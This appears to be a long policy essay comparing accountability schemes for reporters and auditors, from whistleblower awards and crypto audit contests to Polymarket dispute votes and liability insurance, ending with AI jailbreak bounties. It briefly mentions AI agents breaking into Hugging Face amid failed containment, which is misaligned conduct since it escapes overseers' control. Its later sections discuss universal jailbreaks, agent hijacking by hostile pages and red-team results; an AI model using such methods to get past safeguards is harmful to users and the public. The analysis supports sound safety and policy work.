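*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Andrew Call and colleagues, found that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved. This suggests that whistleblowers speed up enforcement overall, but it does not show how long they waited before reporting. Nobody has good data on that delay, because a whistleblower who waited on purpose has a strong reason to hide it.

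Awards could also lead employees to bypass their own company, which might have fixed the problem faster, but most employees who have won SEC awards had first raised the matter internally.

For AI, limited coverage is a bigger problem than either objection, because neither programme pays for reports of unsafe AI as such. If a developer cut a safety test short, an employee could claim an award only if the developer had also misled investors or charged the government for work it had not done properly. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, protects some employees who report serious dangers but offers them no money.

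### When nobody reports anything

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), that only about one corporate fraud in three is normally detected. They compared how much fraud came to light at former clients of Arthur Andersen and at other companies. When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look closely at the old accounts. So if no employee has complained, the company may be honest, or its employees may be afraid or own shares that would lose value. Everyone involved may also have made the same honest mistake and so know of nothing to report.

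Outsiders can learn something from an unclaimed bounty only if they know how hard people searched. Even then, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a flaw that is hard to find. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a program contains the hard flaw in the earlier example. If 20 hunters search and report nothing, that chance falls only to 40 per cent. For the easy flaw, it would fall almost to zero.

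A lack of reported flaws would be more informative if the developer published how many people searched, for how long and with what access, and planted flaws to see how many the searchers found. Few companies do this, and hunters who find nothing seldom say how long they looked. Companies could pay them a fixed fee to search and to record the time they spent.

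## Records of reporters who lose money when they are wrong

Bounty hunters risk only their time, but some other reporters must post a stake. Most staking systems run on blockchains, where a program can hold the deposit and nobody has to go to court to collect it. Insurance is a much older arrangement of the same kind.

### Contests, deposits and cover

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that often holds its users' money. One mistake in the code can let a thief take everything within minutes, and anyone can see the theft on the public ledger. Auditors in other fields seldom get such quick and obvious evidence that they missed something.

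Many projects hire auditors before releasing a smart contract, and some run an audit contest. The project puts up, say, $100,000 and opens its code to anyone for two or three weeks. Judges check the reports and divide the money by how serious each flaw is. If ten people report the same flaw, they share its reward, so contestants have a reason to look where others won't. As with an ordinary bounty, contestants earn nothing for a careful search that finds no flaw and lose nothing if they all miss one.

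Some platforms discourage guesswork by taking deposits. In 2023, a contestant on the platform Sherlock who disputed a judge's ruling had to deposit $10 in USDC, a digital token, and lost it if the challenge failed. Deposits this small deter only guesses that have almost no chance of being right. With a $5,000 reward and a $50 deposit, a guess is worth making if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. A $500 deposit raises that threshold to 9 per cent, but a reporter with a genuine finding then loses $500 if the judge misunderstands it.

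Sherlock also sold cover against thefts that exploited flaws its audits had missed. A project it had audited could buy this cover for 3 per cent of the sum covered per year, or $60,000 for $2 million. Claims were paid from a pool funded by outside investors, who earned interest in return. DL News calculated that, at this price, Sherlock expected each project to make a claim about once in 33 years.

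In March 2023 a thief took $197 million from Euler Finance, a lending service that the crypto auditor Sherlock covered. An outside audit had approved the faulty code. Nobody had reported the flaw in the eight months it was live, even though Euler offered a $1 million bounty, according to OODA Loop. By the day after the theft, Sherlock had agreed to pay Euler $4.5 million and had sent $3.3 million of it, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023).

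The payment covered only about 2 per cent of the theft. According to Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit*, Nexus, another provider of blockchain cover, paid $1 million of Sherlock's cost. The rest came from the pool, so the loss fell mainly on investors who were not responsible for reading Euler's code. Euler's users got their money back because the thief returned it under pressure from a team of investigators, as Roberts described in *How an elite team pressured a hacker* (2023).

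The pool had also lost money on a loan. Sherlock was paying its investors about 19 per cent a year while charging 3 per cent for cover, and it had lent out some of their deposits to earn more. One borrower, Orthogonal Trading, defaulted after the FTX exchange collapsed, which cost the pool $4 million, nearly as much as the Euler claim. A stake cannot compensate anyone if it is lost before the mistake is discovered, so a regulator that required AI auditors to post one would also have to control where the money was kept.

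### Do audited projects lose less?

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) counted 218 attacks over four years. Of these, 105 (48 per cent) hit projects that had already had at least one public audit, and those attacks accounted for about $4.3 billion of the $7.8 billion lost. The count includes only successfully attacked projects, so it does not show that audits are useless.

The same 218 attacks could make audits look helpful or harmful, depending on how many projects had been audited. Suppose there were 3,000 projects. If 2,000 had been audited, attackers hit 5 per cent of the audited projects and 11 per cent of the others. If only 1,000 had been audited, attackers hit 11 per cent of the audited projects and 6 per cent of the others.

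Even a full count would not show how well audits work. Projects that hold a lot of money attract both auditors and thieves, which makes audits look less effective than they are. Careful teams are also more likely to pay for an audit, which makes audits look more effective. A fair test would need something like the random assignment in Gujarat.

The attacks do show how often audits left out what was later attacked. Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026), in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, used data from the security company ack3 to examine 135 attacks from the first half of 2026. They found a public audit before 68 of the attacks. In 46 of these cases, the attacker got in through something that no identified audit had covered. At least one audit had covered it in 20 cases, and the other two were unclear. The 46 attacks accounted for 94 per cent of the money lost in the 68 cases,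 or 72 per cent without the two largest attacks. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* similarly reports that nine of the twelve largest attacks on audited projects had causes that a smart contract audit would not normally cover, such as phishing or stolen keys.

So even if every auditor had staked money on the code it examined, at most 22 of the 135 attacks could have put a stake at risk. An AI auditor that staked money on a model's safeguards would likewise keep its money if a thief stole the model and removed the safeguards. A promise that covered more kinds of failure would be more useful to the public, but an auditor would want far more money for it and might have no control over much of what it covered.

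### Voting on what happened

Polymarket lets people bet on events such as elections and ceasefires. It settles many of these bets through UMA, a blockchain project whose token holders vote on disputed facts. A proposer submits an answer with a bond, usually $750. Anyone who disagrees typically has two hours to challenge it by posting the same amount. According to Polymarket, the first challenge starts a new round with a new proposal. If someone challenges that proposal too, a debate of one or two days follows, then a vote that takes about 48 hours.

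Token holders must stake their tokens to vote, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake, typically about 0.1 per cent. In early December 2026, a question about whether Bitcoin's creator had moved any coins reached the final stage after people challenged two successive "yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

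The bonds seem to work well for simple questions. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 159,447 proposals on the blockchain up to November 2025 and only 1,604 disputes, about one per hundred. When a second challenge followed, the typical question was settled about three to four days later.

Most disputes that reach a vote also have a mundane explanation. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54 per cent of them, voters decided that the proposer had answered too early, for instance before the deadline had passed.

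Few reports were disputed, but people were probably still checking them, because anyone who has bet on "no" has a good reason to challenge a false "yes". Without that incentive, a low rate of disputes could mean that nobody was checking, which is the verifier's dilemma. A clean report on an AI model has no natural opponents like these bettors, because the people it might harm don't know that they are the ones at risk and have no money staked on the auditor's answer.

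### The Ukraine minerals dispute

In March 2025, Polymarket users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes" as the answer, and it was upheld after a challenge and a vote. Many users suspected that a "whale", someone with enough tokens to sway the vote, was responsible. CoinDesk (2025) reported that Polymarket called the outcome unexpected and conceded that the market had closed too soon, but denied that this was a market failure justifying refunds.

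Voters may have gone along with an answer they thought was wrong. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on prediction markets, suggests that people may be afraid to vote for the truth if they see large holders backing the other side, because voters in the minority pay a penalty. It found that five wallets controlled 45.6 per cent of UMA's votes and 13 controlled more than 65 per cent, enough to decide any question.

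The penalty for voting with the minority is small compared with what a voter may have bet on the outcome. A voter with $1 million in staked tokens loses about $1,000, so a $20,000 bet matters far more. UMA relies partly on large holders fearing that a scandal would reduce the value of their tokens. But *SoK* points out that a lower token price also makes the next attack cheaper.

Liu and colleagues compared the amount of money in each disputed market with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. In 24 of about 3,000 markets, the money was worth more than the tokens. This count may overstate the danger, because an attacker could seldom win all the money in a market, or may understate it, because a successful attacker keeps the tokens.

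### New rules and new disputes

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a change that let Polymarket accept proposed answers only from an approved list of proposers. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) presented the change as a way to give one customer more control without weakening UMA's authority over disputes. The list favoured proposers with good records and was meant to prevent needless disputes in simple markets such as sport, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). By November the list had 177 addresses.

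Those are UMA's own figures for a single month, but experienced proposers plausibly make fewer mistakes. The change did nothing about the voters, who were the problem in the minerals case. UMA's voters ruled on 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Market Briefs. Polymarket was growing quickly, so the increase does not show that proposals were getting worse.

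In May 2026, two newspapers looked for voters who had bet on the questions they were deciding. Barron's (2026) checked a random sample of 50 disputes and found such voters in 36, always voting for the side they had bet on. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60 per cent of active voters to Polymarket accounts, but found voters with a financial interest in only about one dispute in five, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The two analyses covered different periods and may have linked tokens to bets in different ways.

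It is less clear that the bets changed anyone's vote, because a person who honestly believes the answer is "yes" would both bet on it and vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicts were too small to matter, and Polymarket pointed to the penalties for incorrect votes. But a court would not let even a sincere juror bet on the verdict. DL News had earlier found that prominent members of one chat group rarely lost money on disputed markets. One of the group's most successful members denied any wrongdoing and said members often disagreed.

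The largest disputes have been about wording. In June 2026, $345 million depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders had half the votes, Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (2026). Another market, worth $85 million according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, was about whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by a deadline. Strategy had sold some in time but announced the sale only after the deadline. The market resolved to "no", and traders sued Polymarket. A lawsuit that Vigna described in July in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (2026) alleges that Polymarket's process for finding the truth can be manipulated.

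The questions in these cases had no agreed answer, so better voters would not have settled them. In 2024, UMA's voters ruled that there was too little evidence that Donald Trump's son Barron had been involved in launching a digital token. Polymarket objected to the ruling, and Lambur told DL News that the voters had chosen "the least bad answer". A panel deciding whether an AI model was "safe" when an auditor signed the report would often face a similar problem. Its task would be easier if the auditor had signed a narrower claim, such as that the model refused at least 99 per cent of a fixed set of requests.

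### A court above the voters

Liu and colleagues propose adding a second stage, in which anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to check it. If the reviewer agreed, the voters responsible would lose their stakes, and some of that money would go to the people they had harmed. Each market would need enough stake to make cheating unprofitable, and any market too big for the available stake would go straight to the reviewer.

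This would also require paying voters to read the evidence. In simulations based on past disputes, the payment needed was less than $500 in 99 per cent of markets, even when careful checking cost each voter $4 on average. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover that payment. Checking an AI audit costs far more, and far fewer people can do it.

The proposal depends on an honest reviewer who can find the truth. It therefore assumes that a correct answer exists, so Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions. For AI audits, the reviewer could be a government institute. This would cost the institute less than conducting every audit itself, because it would examine only disputed reports.

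### Kleros juries

Kleros, a blockchain court that opened in 2018, draws its jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens, and a larger stake raises the chance of selection. A typical case starts with three jurors. Each appeal costs more than the last and brings in a larger panel, of seven jurors, then 15, then 31. Jurors in every round gain or lose money according to whether they agreed with the final decision.

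Larger panels are much harder to capture by buying tokens. Someone who owns 30 per cent of the stake has a 22 per cent chance of getting a majority on a panel of three, but only a 1 per cent chance on a panel of 31. *SoK* recommends larger panels on appeal because they make an attack more expensive without raising the cost of routine cases. The loser must still be able to afford the appeal.

There is little independent evidence on how often Kleros juries are right. Jurors are paid to agree, so a high rate of agreement would not prove that they were accurate. Many of their cases have been small, such as whether a token qualified for a list. But their verdicts can have legal force. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award in a rent dispute that Kleros jurors had decided.

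### What a lack of penalties means

Slashing is rare on Ethereum, the largest blockchain that relies on stakes. By 2025, only around 500 of its more than a million validators, the computers that approve transactions, had been slashed. Most seem to have been slashed for accidents, such as an operator running the same validator on two machines. The usual offence is signing two contradictory messages. Anyone who has both messages can prove it, so probably few validators cheated in this way.

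A similar record at Optimism would have meant much less. Optimism processes transactions outside Ethereum, which makes them cheaper, and then posts the results to Ethereum. Outsiders are supposed to be able to challenge a false result in such systems and take the poster's deposit. But Optimism had no working system for these challenges from late 2021 until June 2024, so nobody could have lost a deposit for posting a false result.

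EigenLayer, which lets people also pledge their Ethereum stakes to other services, attracted billions of dollars in deposits before it introduced slashing in April 2025. Until then, a service could advertise a large stake even though no mistake could reduce it.

Checks can also measure the wrong thing. Helium pays people to provide wireless coverage and has nearby devices confirm one another's locations, while Filecoin confiscates deposits from storage companies that fail to prove they have kept a file. Qazi notes that suppliers have still carried out substantial attacks on both networks by faking their locations or trading with themselves. A company can prove to Filecoin that it is storing a file even if no real customer wanted it stored.

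A count of penalties is hard to interpret unless we know how many checks took place, what they could detect, and whether a failed check led to a penalty. The same would be true of a report that no auditor in an AI auditing scheme had lost its stake in five years.

### Stakes behind AI outputs

Several recent designs back the output of AI models with stakes. Alves and colleagues' EigenAI uses EigenLayer's deposits. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer, and anyone can challenge the answer for a limited time. A randomly chosen committee then repeats the computation on protected hardware and votes on whether the result is identical. If at least two-thirds of the votes are yes, the answer stands. Otherwise, the operator is slashed. A customer can also ask a few verifiers for a cheaper "light audit", which carries no penalty.

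The committee members have much less room for opinion than UMA's voters, because an honest member only has to compare two files. The system still relies on honest members controlling at least two-thirds of the stake behind the committee. Crystal and colleagues describe a stricter rule at the storage network Shelby, where participants can lose their stake only for a missing or invalid cryptographic proof, not by a vote. A dishonest majority therefore cannot punish an honest minority.

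Repeating a computation shows what a model produced, but not whether the model is safe. If a model gives a customer instructions for making a poison, anyone who honestly repeats the computation gets the same instructions, and the operator keeps its stake. In an AI audit, the method could at least prove that the auditor ran its tests on the model it named.

### Insurers who inspected

In the 1890s, fire insurers had to decide whether to cover buildings with electric light, a new technology that caused fires. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago, opened a small laboratory in 1894 to test electrical products. He was backed by insurers who would have to pay for any fires. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, now known as UL.

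Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, so it has the same conflict of interest as many other certifiers. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that UL has stayed reliable because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it could burn, so they want a serious test. UL had also built its reputation while it answered to the insurers. UL's history supports Weil's view that insurers can create a good tester, but it also suggests that a tester can remain good after manufacturers start paying for its tests.

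Boiler insurers inspected boilers themselves. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards, and much of the premium paid for these visits. An owner who ignored an inspector's advice could lose the insurance.

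Boilers became much safer over the following decades, partly because of insurers, but also because engineers learned to build better boilers and states began to pass safety laws. Insurers could also turn away the worst boilers, so a low explosion rate among their customers does not prove that inspection prevented explosions. Even so, inspectors could see corrosion and measure pressure, and explosions were frequent enough for them to learn which signs mattered.

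Cyber insurers have a weaker record. *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), by Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, examines how insurers might improve their clients' security, such as by inspecting it, requiring precautions, or sending experts after an attack. Woods and Moore found that market conditions limited how much of this insurers did. An insurer that asked too many questions could lose the sale to one that asked fewer. Insurers raised prices and began to insist on basic precautions only after heavy losses from ransomware around 2020.

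In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt more generally that insurers usually have enough information or incentive to regulate their clients well. Research on how to prevent losses is expensive, and competitors can copy the results. An insurer can also profit from a dangerous client by charging more, without making the client safer. Or it can exclude the worst risks from the policy, which limits its own losses but doesn't protect the public.

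### Weil's proposal for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, as an alternative to bills under which developers would hire licensed private verifiers. The government would decide how much cover each developer needed and make sure insurers could pay. Insurers would examine the developers, using their own experts or an independent firm, and could refuse to renew a developer's cover until it fixed a problem.

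The developer would still choose and pay its insurer, so it could shop around. But an insurer that covered a reckless developer at a low premium would have to pay for the harm that followed, whereas a lenient auditor usually keeps its fee. Weil compares this with US car insurance, where insurers fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers have a reason to want honest tests because they pay for many of the injuries.

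An insurer would also be in a stronger position to get access than most AI auditors are today, because a developer that could not legally operate without insurance would have to show insurers enough to get a quote. Weil expects insurers to charge more where they cannot judge the risk, which would reward developers for being open.

Liability must work reasonably well for any of this to happen. An insurer pays only if a court would hold its client responsible. If a criminal uses several AI models to plan an attack, the victims may be unable to prove which one made the attack possible. An insurer that expects such claims to fail has little reason to prevent the harm.

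#### Thin data

AI insurers have few serious claims to study, whereas car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, and a model may change before anyone learns much from the claims it produces. Weil replies that insurers do not need to know the exact probability of a disaster, only the price at which they are willing to take the risk. Insurers covered satellite launches before satellites had a record of losses, and in 1957 they formed pools to insure nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They could set AI premiums using what they can observe, such as a model's test results and how the developer uses it. Policies would usually last a year, and a big change, such as training a much more capable model, would trigger a new assessment.

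These precedents show that insurers will enter a new field, but not that their first prices are accurate. Nuclear insurers also had help from the 1957 Price–Anderson Act, which limited the total liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers had to cover only $60 million. And if insurers base premiums on test results, a developer can lower its premium by training a model to do well on those tests.

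#### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when one client's loss doesn't make another's much more likely. If 100,000 drivers each have a 5 per cent chance of an accident this year, their insurer will almost certainly see between 4,800 and 5,200 accidents. But an AI insurer might have only five large clients, with similar training methods and weaknesses. A new way of defeating safeguards could lead to claims against all five in the same week.

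After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, some insurers refused to pay, arguing that it was an act of war. The drug company Merck spent years in court over a claim for about $1.4 billion. An AI developer's insurer might also refuse to pay after a large attack, and the victims would then have to wait for compensation.

Weil suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as the owners of American nuclear reactors do. This would make more money available for each claim and give developers a reason to watch one another. The government could also share extreme losses with insurers, as it does for terrorism under a programme that caps payouts at $100 billion a year. Both schemes would help compensate victims, but neither would make the losses less likely to coincide, and a generous government guarantee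 would give insurers less reason to be strict.

#### Catastrophes that nobody could pay for

Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion and accepts that an AI catastrophe could cost more. No insurer could pay such a claim, so the risk of one has little effect on the premium. The table shows what an insurer with $10 billion in assets would expect to pay for three kinds of harm.

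| Chance in a year | Cost of the harm | Average cost to society per year | Average cost to the insurer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The third risk is by far the most serious, but it raises the premium only as much as the first does. Like an auditor with too few assets, the insurer is judgment-proof, but on a larger scale.

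Weil concedes this, and says that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones, and he wants the government to keep overseeing the risks that premiums don't reflect. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that almost happened. The developer would then still exist to pay, but a court would have to estimate how close the disaster had been.

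His main reply is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and extreme harm. Better protection against model theft, for instance, reduces everyday claims and makes it harder for terrorists to get the model. He cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example, because it involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to much worse harm.

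This is a good argument for insuring ordinary harm, but it only partly applies to catastrophic harm. A model that behaves well until it has the chance to do great damage would generate no claims beforehand. Ordinary claims would also give an insurer little reason to pay for research into whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

Weil also expects the government to need little expertise in AI, since it would only set the amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. Both tasks seem to require more than that. Officials would need some idea of what a model could do, both to choose between requiring $1 billion and $50 billion of cover and to judge whether an insurer had set aside enough money.

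### Who decides, how soon, and how much is at stake

| Who has money at risk | Who decides that they were wrong | Usual delay | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum validators | A program that compares two signed messages | Hours or less | Part or all of the deposit |
| Sherlock's investors | Sherlock's claims process, after a public theft | Days | The sum covered, which was $4.5 million for Euler |
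| Proposers of answers on Polymarket | Bettors who challenge them, then UMA's voters | Hours to days | Usually $750 |
| UMA's voters | The other voters | Days | A small share of the stake |
| Liability insurers | The insurer itself, then a court | Months to years | The policy limit |

A penalty is most convincing when the people who impose it gain nothing from their decision. Ethereum's validators cannot dispute a proof that they signed two contradictory messages. By contrast, UMA's voters can bet on the questions they decide, and an insurer makes the first decision on claims it would have to pay. A panel that judged AI auditors would need members who had no business with the developer or the auditor's rivals, which would be hard to arrange in such a small field.

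Delay matters because a stake has to stay locked up until it is clear whether the reporter was right. Thieves exposed the flaw in Euler's code after eight months, and they have a strong incentive to search code that holds a lot of money. A dangerous ability in an AI model might stay hidden for years, and by then the developer would have replaced the model and the auditor might have closed.

In nearly all of these systems, the amounts at stake are also much smaller than the possible harm. Sherlock's cover, for example, was worth about 2 per cent of what Euler lost. A $750 bond can be enough when thousands of bettors are watching for a false answer, because the chance of discovery is high. Similarly, a $1 million stake might be a reasonable penalty for an AI auditor who invents test results that a second team could check next month, but it would hardly matter for a promise that a model will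 never help to cause a catastrophe.

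## Bounties for flaws in AI models

In 2024 OpenAI paid bug hunters for flaws in its software, but not for getting a model to say bad things. It explained that model safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly, and asked people to report them through a web form.

Developers have since begun to pay people who find some of these failures, particularly jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Most of the money is for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for a wide range of forbidden requests.

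### What developers pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers problems such as hostile text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Ordinary jailbreaks still earn nothing.

OpenAI runs a separate, private bounty for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the model answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the test to five questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

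Anthropic's reward for a universal jailbreak has risen from $15,000 to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025) and then to $35,000. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also covers biological threats. Hunters must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, then get free access to a copy of the latest model with its safeguards. They may say they took part, but need permission to describe any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic alone decides how much a finding is worth.

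Google and Microsoft have paid mainly for AI flaws that endanger users' data or accounts. When Google opened a separate AI bounty in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report harmful answers from inside the product. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant also excluded answers that were merely wrong or offensive.

| Bounty | What earns the top reward | Top reward | Who may enter |
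|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional flaw in its software | $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
| OpenAI, safety | A serious and repeatable way to abuse its products | $7,500 | Anyone |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Anthropic, model safety | A universal jailbreak for biology | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| Google, AI products (2025 terms) | A security flaw in a leading product | $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone |
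| Microsoft, Copilot (2025 terms) | A critical security flaw | $30,000 | Anyone |

OpenAI will pay over three times as much for a software flaw as for a jailbreak that might help with a biological weapon. One reason may be that its engineers can usually fix software flaws. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration of a software flaw because it helps engineers develop a fix.

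### Results so far

The fullest results come from a public challenge Anthropic held in February 2025 to test new filters. Over a week, 339 people sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four entrants succeeded, one of them with a clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time.

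In an earlier private test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A developer could keep a prize unclaimed by making its model refuse nearly everything, so an unclaimed prize means little unless the developer also publishes how often the model refuses ordinary users.

A larger competition in March and April 2025 tested AI agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every agent failed at least some of the time. The organisers spent less than $3 in prizes per success, so they were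 in effect paying for a comparison of the 22 agents under the same attack rather than for individual flaws. Such a comparison is closer to what an auditor supplies.

OpenAI has said less about its biology bounties. It announced the $50,000 reward without reporting the number of entrants, submissions or payments, so readers cannot tell whether it doubled the prize because nobody had won it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by SC Media, a public bounty for the model drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. The attempts produced no universal jailbreak, but two narrow ones worked on simpler tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

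### Flaws that come and go

A software flaw usually occurs every time someone repeats the same steps, but a model can answer the same prompt differently on each run. Anthropic does not reward a report on its software if staff cannot reproduce the problem by following the report's steps. The same rule would be unfair for a jailbreak that works half the time, because payment would depend on luck.

OpenAI's safety bounty requires a hijacking attack to work in at least 50 per cent of attempts. Checking this reliably takes more than a few runs. If staff try an attack four times and accept it when it works at least twice, they will wrongly accept an attack with a true success rate of 40 per cent about 52 per cent of the time. They will also wrongly reject an attack with a true success rate of 60 per cent about 18 per cent of the time. With 100 runs, both errors fall to 3 per cent or less. Running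 a short prompt 100 times costs little, but the tests become expensive if each run takes an agent an hour and an expert has to read the result.

The threshold also excludes attacks that rarely succeed but reach many targets. If a hostile web page hijacks only 1% of the agents that visit it, and 10,000 visit, it hijacks about 100. A bounty could instead pay in proportion to the success rate and the number of people exposed, though that number would often be a guess.

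Researchers and developers sometimes disagree about what the model produced. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher shared examples of supposed jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only public information. The developer has the logs that could settle such a question, but it is also the party that would have to pay the bounty.

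### A dispute over severity

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards, and it had identified several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and argued that it did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. No bounty could have set a price that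 both sides would accept, because Anthropic considered the finding trivial and the government considered it serious enough to take a leading model off the market.

Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. The Amazon finding would probably get that rating if Anthropic's account of it is right. Anthropic developed the scale with partners that include Amazon, but it had just been a party to this dispute, and governments may want a scale of their own.

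Severity on this scale also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Bounty rules would have to specify whether a report is judged by the tools available on the day the hunter sent it or on the day staff review it.

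The scale has another flaw as a basis for setting rewards. A jailbreak scores higher if it is public or easy to find, and gets zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter has kept it secret. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but if rewards followed the total score, a hunter would earn less for finding something difficult and more for leaking it. Anthropic does not say that rewards will follow the scale.

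### The same flaw, reworded

Anthropic rewards only "novel" universal jailbreaks, to avoid paying for the same jailbreak in different words. It decides whether a new prompt is a new method but doesn't publish the earlier jailbreaks, so a bounty hunter whose report is rejected as a duplicate cannot check that decision.

OpenAI's terms for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 avoided most of this problem by offering the full prize only for the first success. But that gave hunters little reason to look for a second, unrelated method after someone had won, even though OpenAI would need to know about both.

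A fairer test might be to wait for the fix, and count two jailbreaks as one flaw if the fix for the first also blocks the second. If the second still works, its finder gets a full reward. But hunters would have to wait longer for their money, and a developer could delay a fix or make it very broad. Anthropic's new filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

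Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, sells its knowledge of them and so benefits if people think they are common, but its figures still suggest real improvement. It is unclear who deserves a reward when an old prompt works on a new model, because the person who resubmits it gives the developer useful information about the model without discovering anything new about jailbreaks.

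### Flaws that nobody can fix or that everyone shares

OpenAI's original objection, that it could not fix model problems one at a time, still limits what it pays for. Outside the listed categories, its safety bounty considers a flaw only if specific steps would fix it. On Anthropic's severity scale, by contrast, staff may raise a flaw's rating when no fix is likely soon. Anthropic's approach makes more sense for customers, because a lasting flaw is worse than one engineers can fix quickly, but a developer has less use for a report it cannot act on.

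Secrecy is also harder to justify when a flaw has no fix, because a hunter who must stay silent until it is fixed may have to do so indefinitely. Publishing a working method for getting a model's help with a biological weapon would be reckless, but a developer could say that an unfixed flaw exists, and roughly how serious it is, without revealing the method.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the bounty hunter could try to collect a reward from each company, and each company could wait for another to pay. Confidentiality makes this worse, because someone who finds a universal jailbreak under Anthropic's bounty needs Anthropic's permission before warning OpenAI that the same method works on its model. Zou and colleagues found that attacks on one agent often worked on others, so jailbreaks that affect several companies are probably common.

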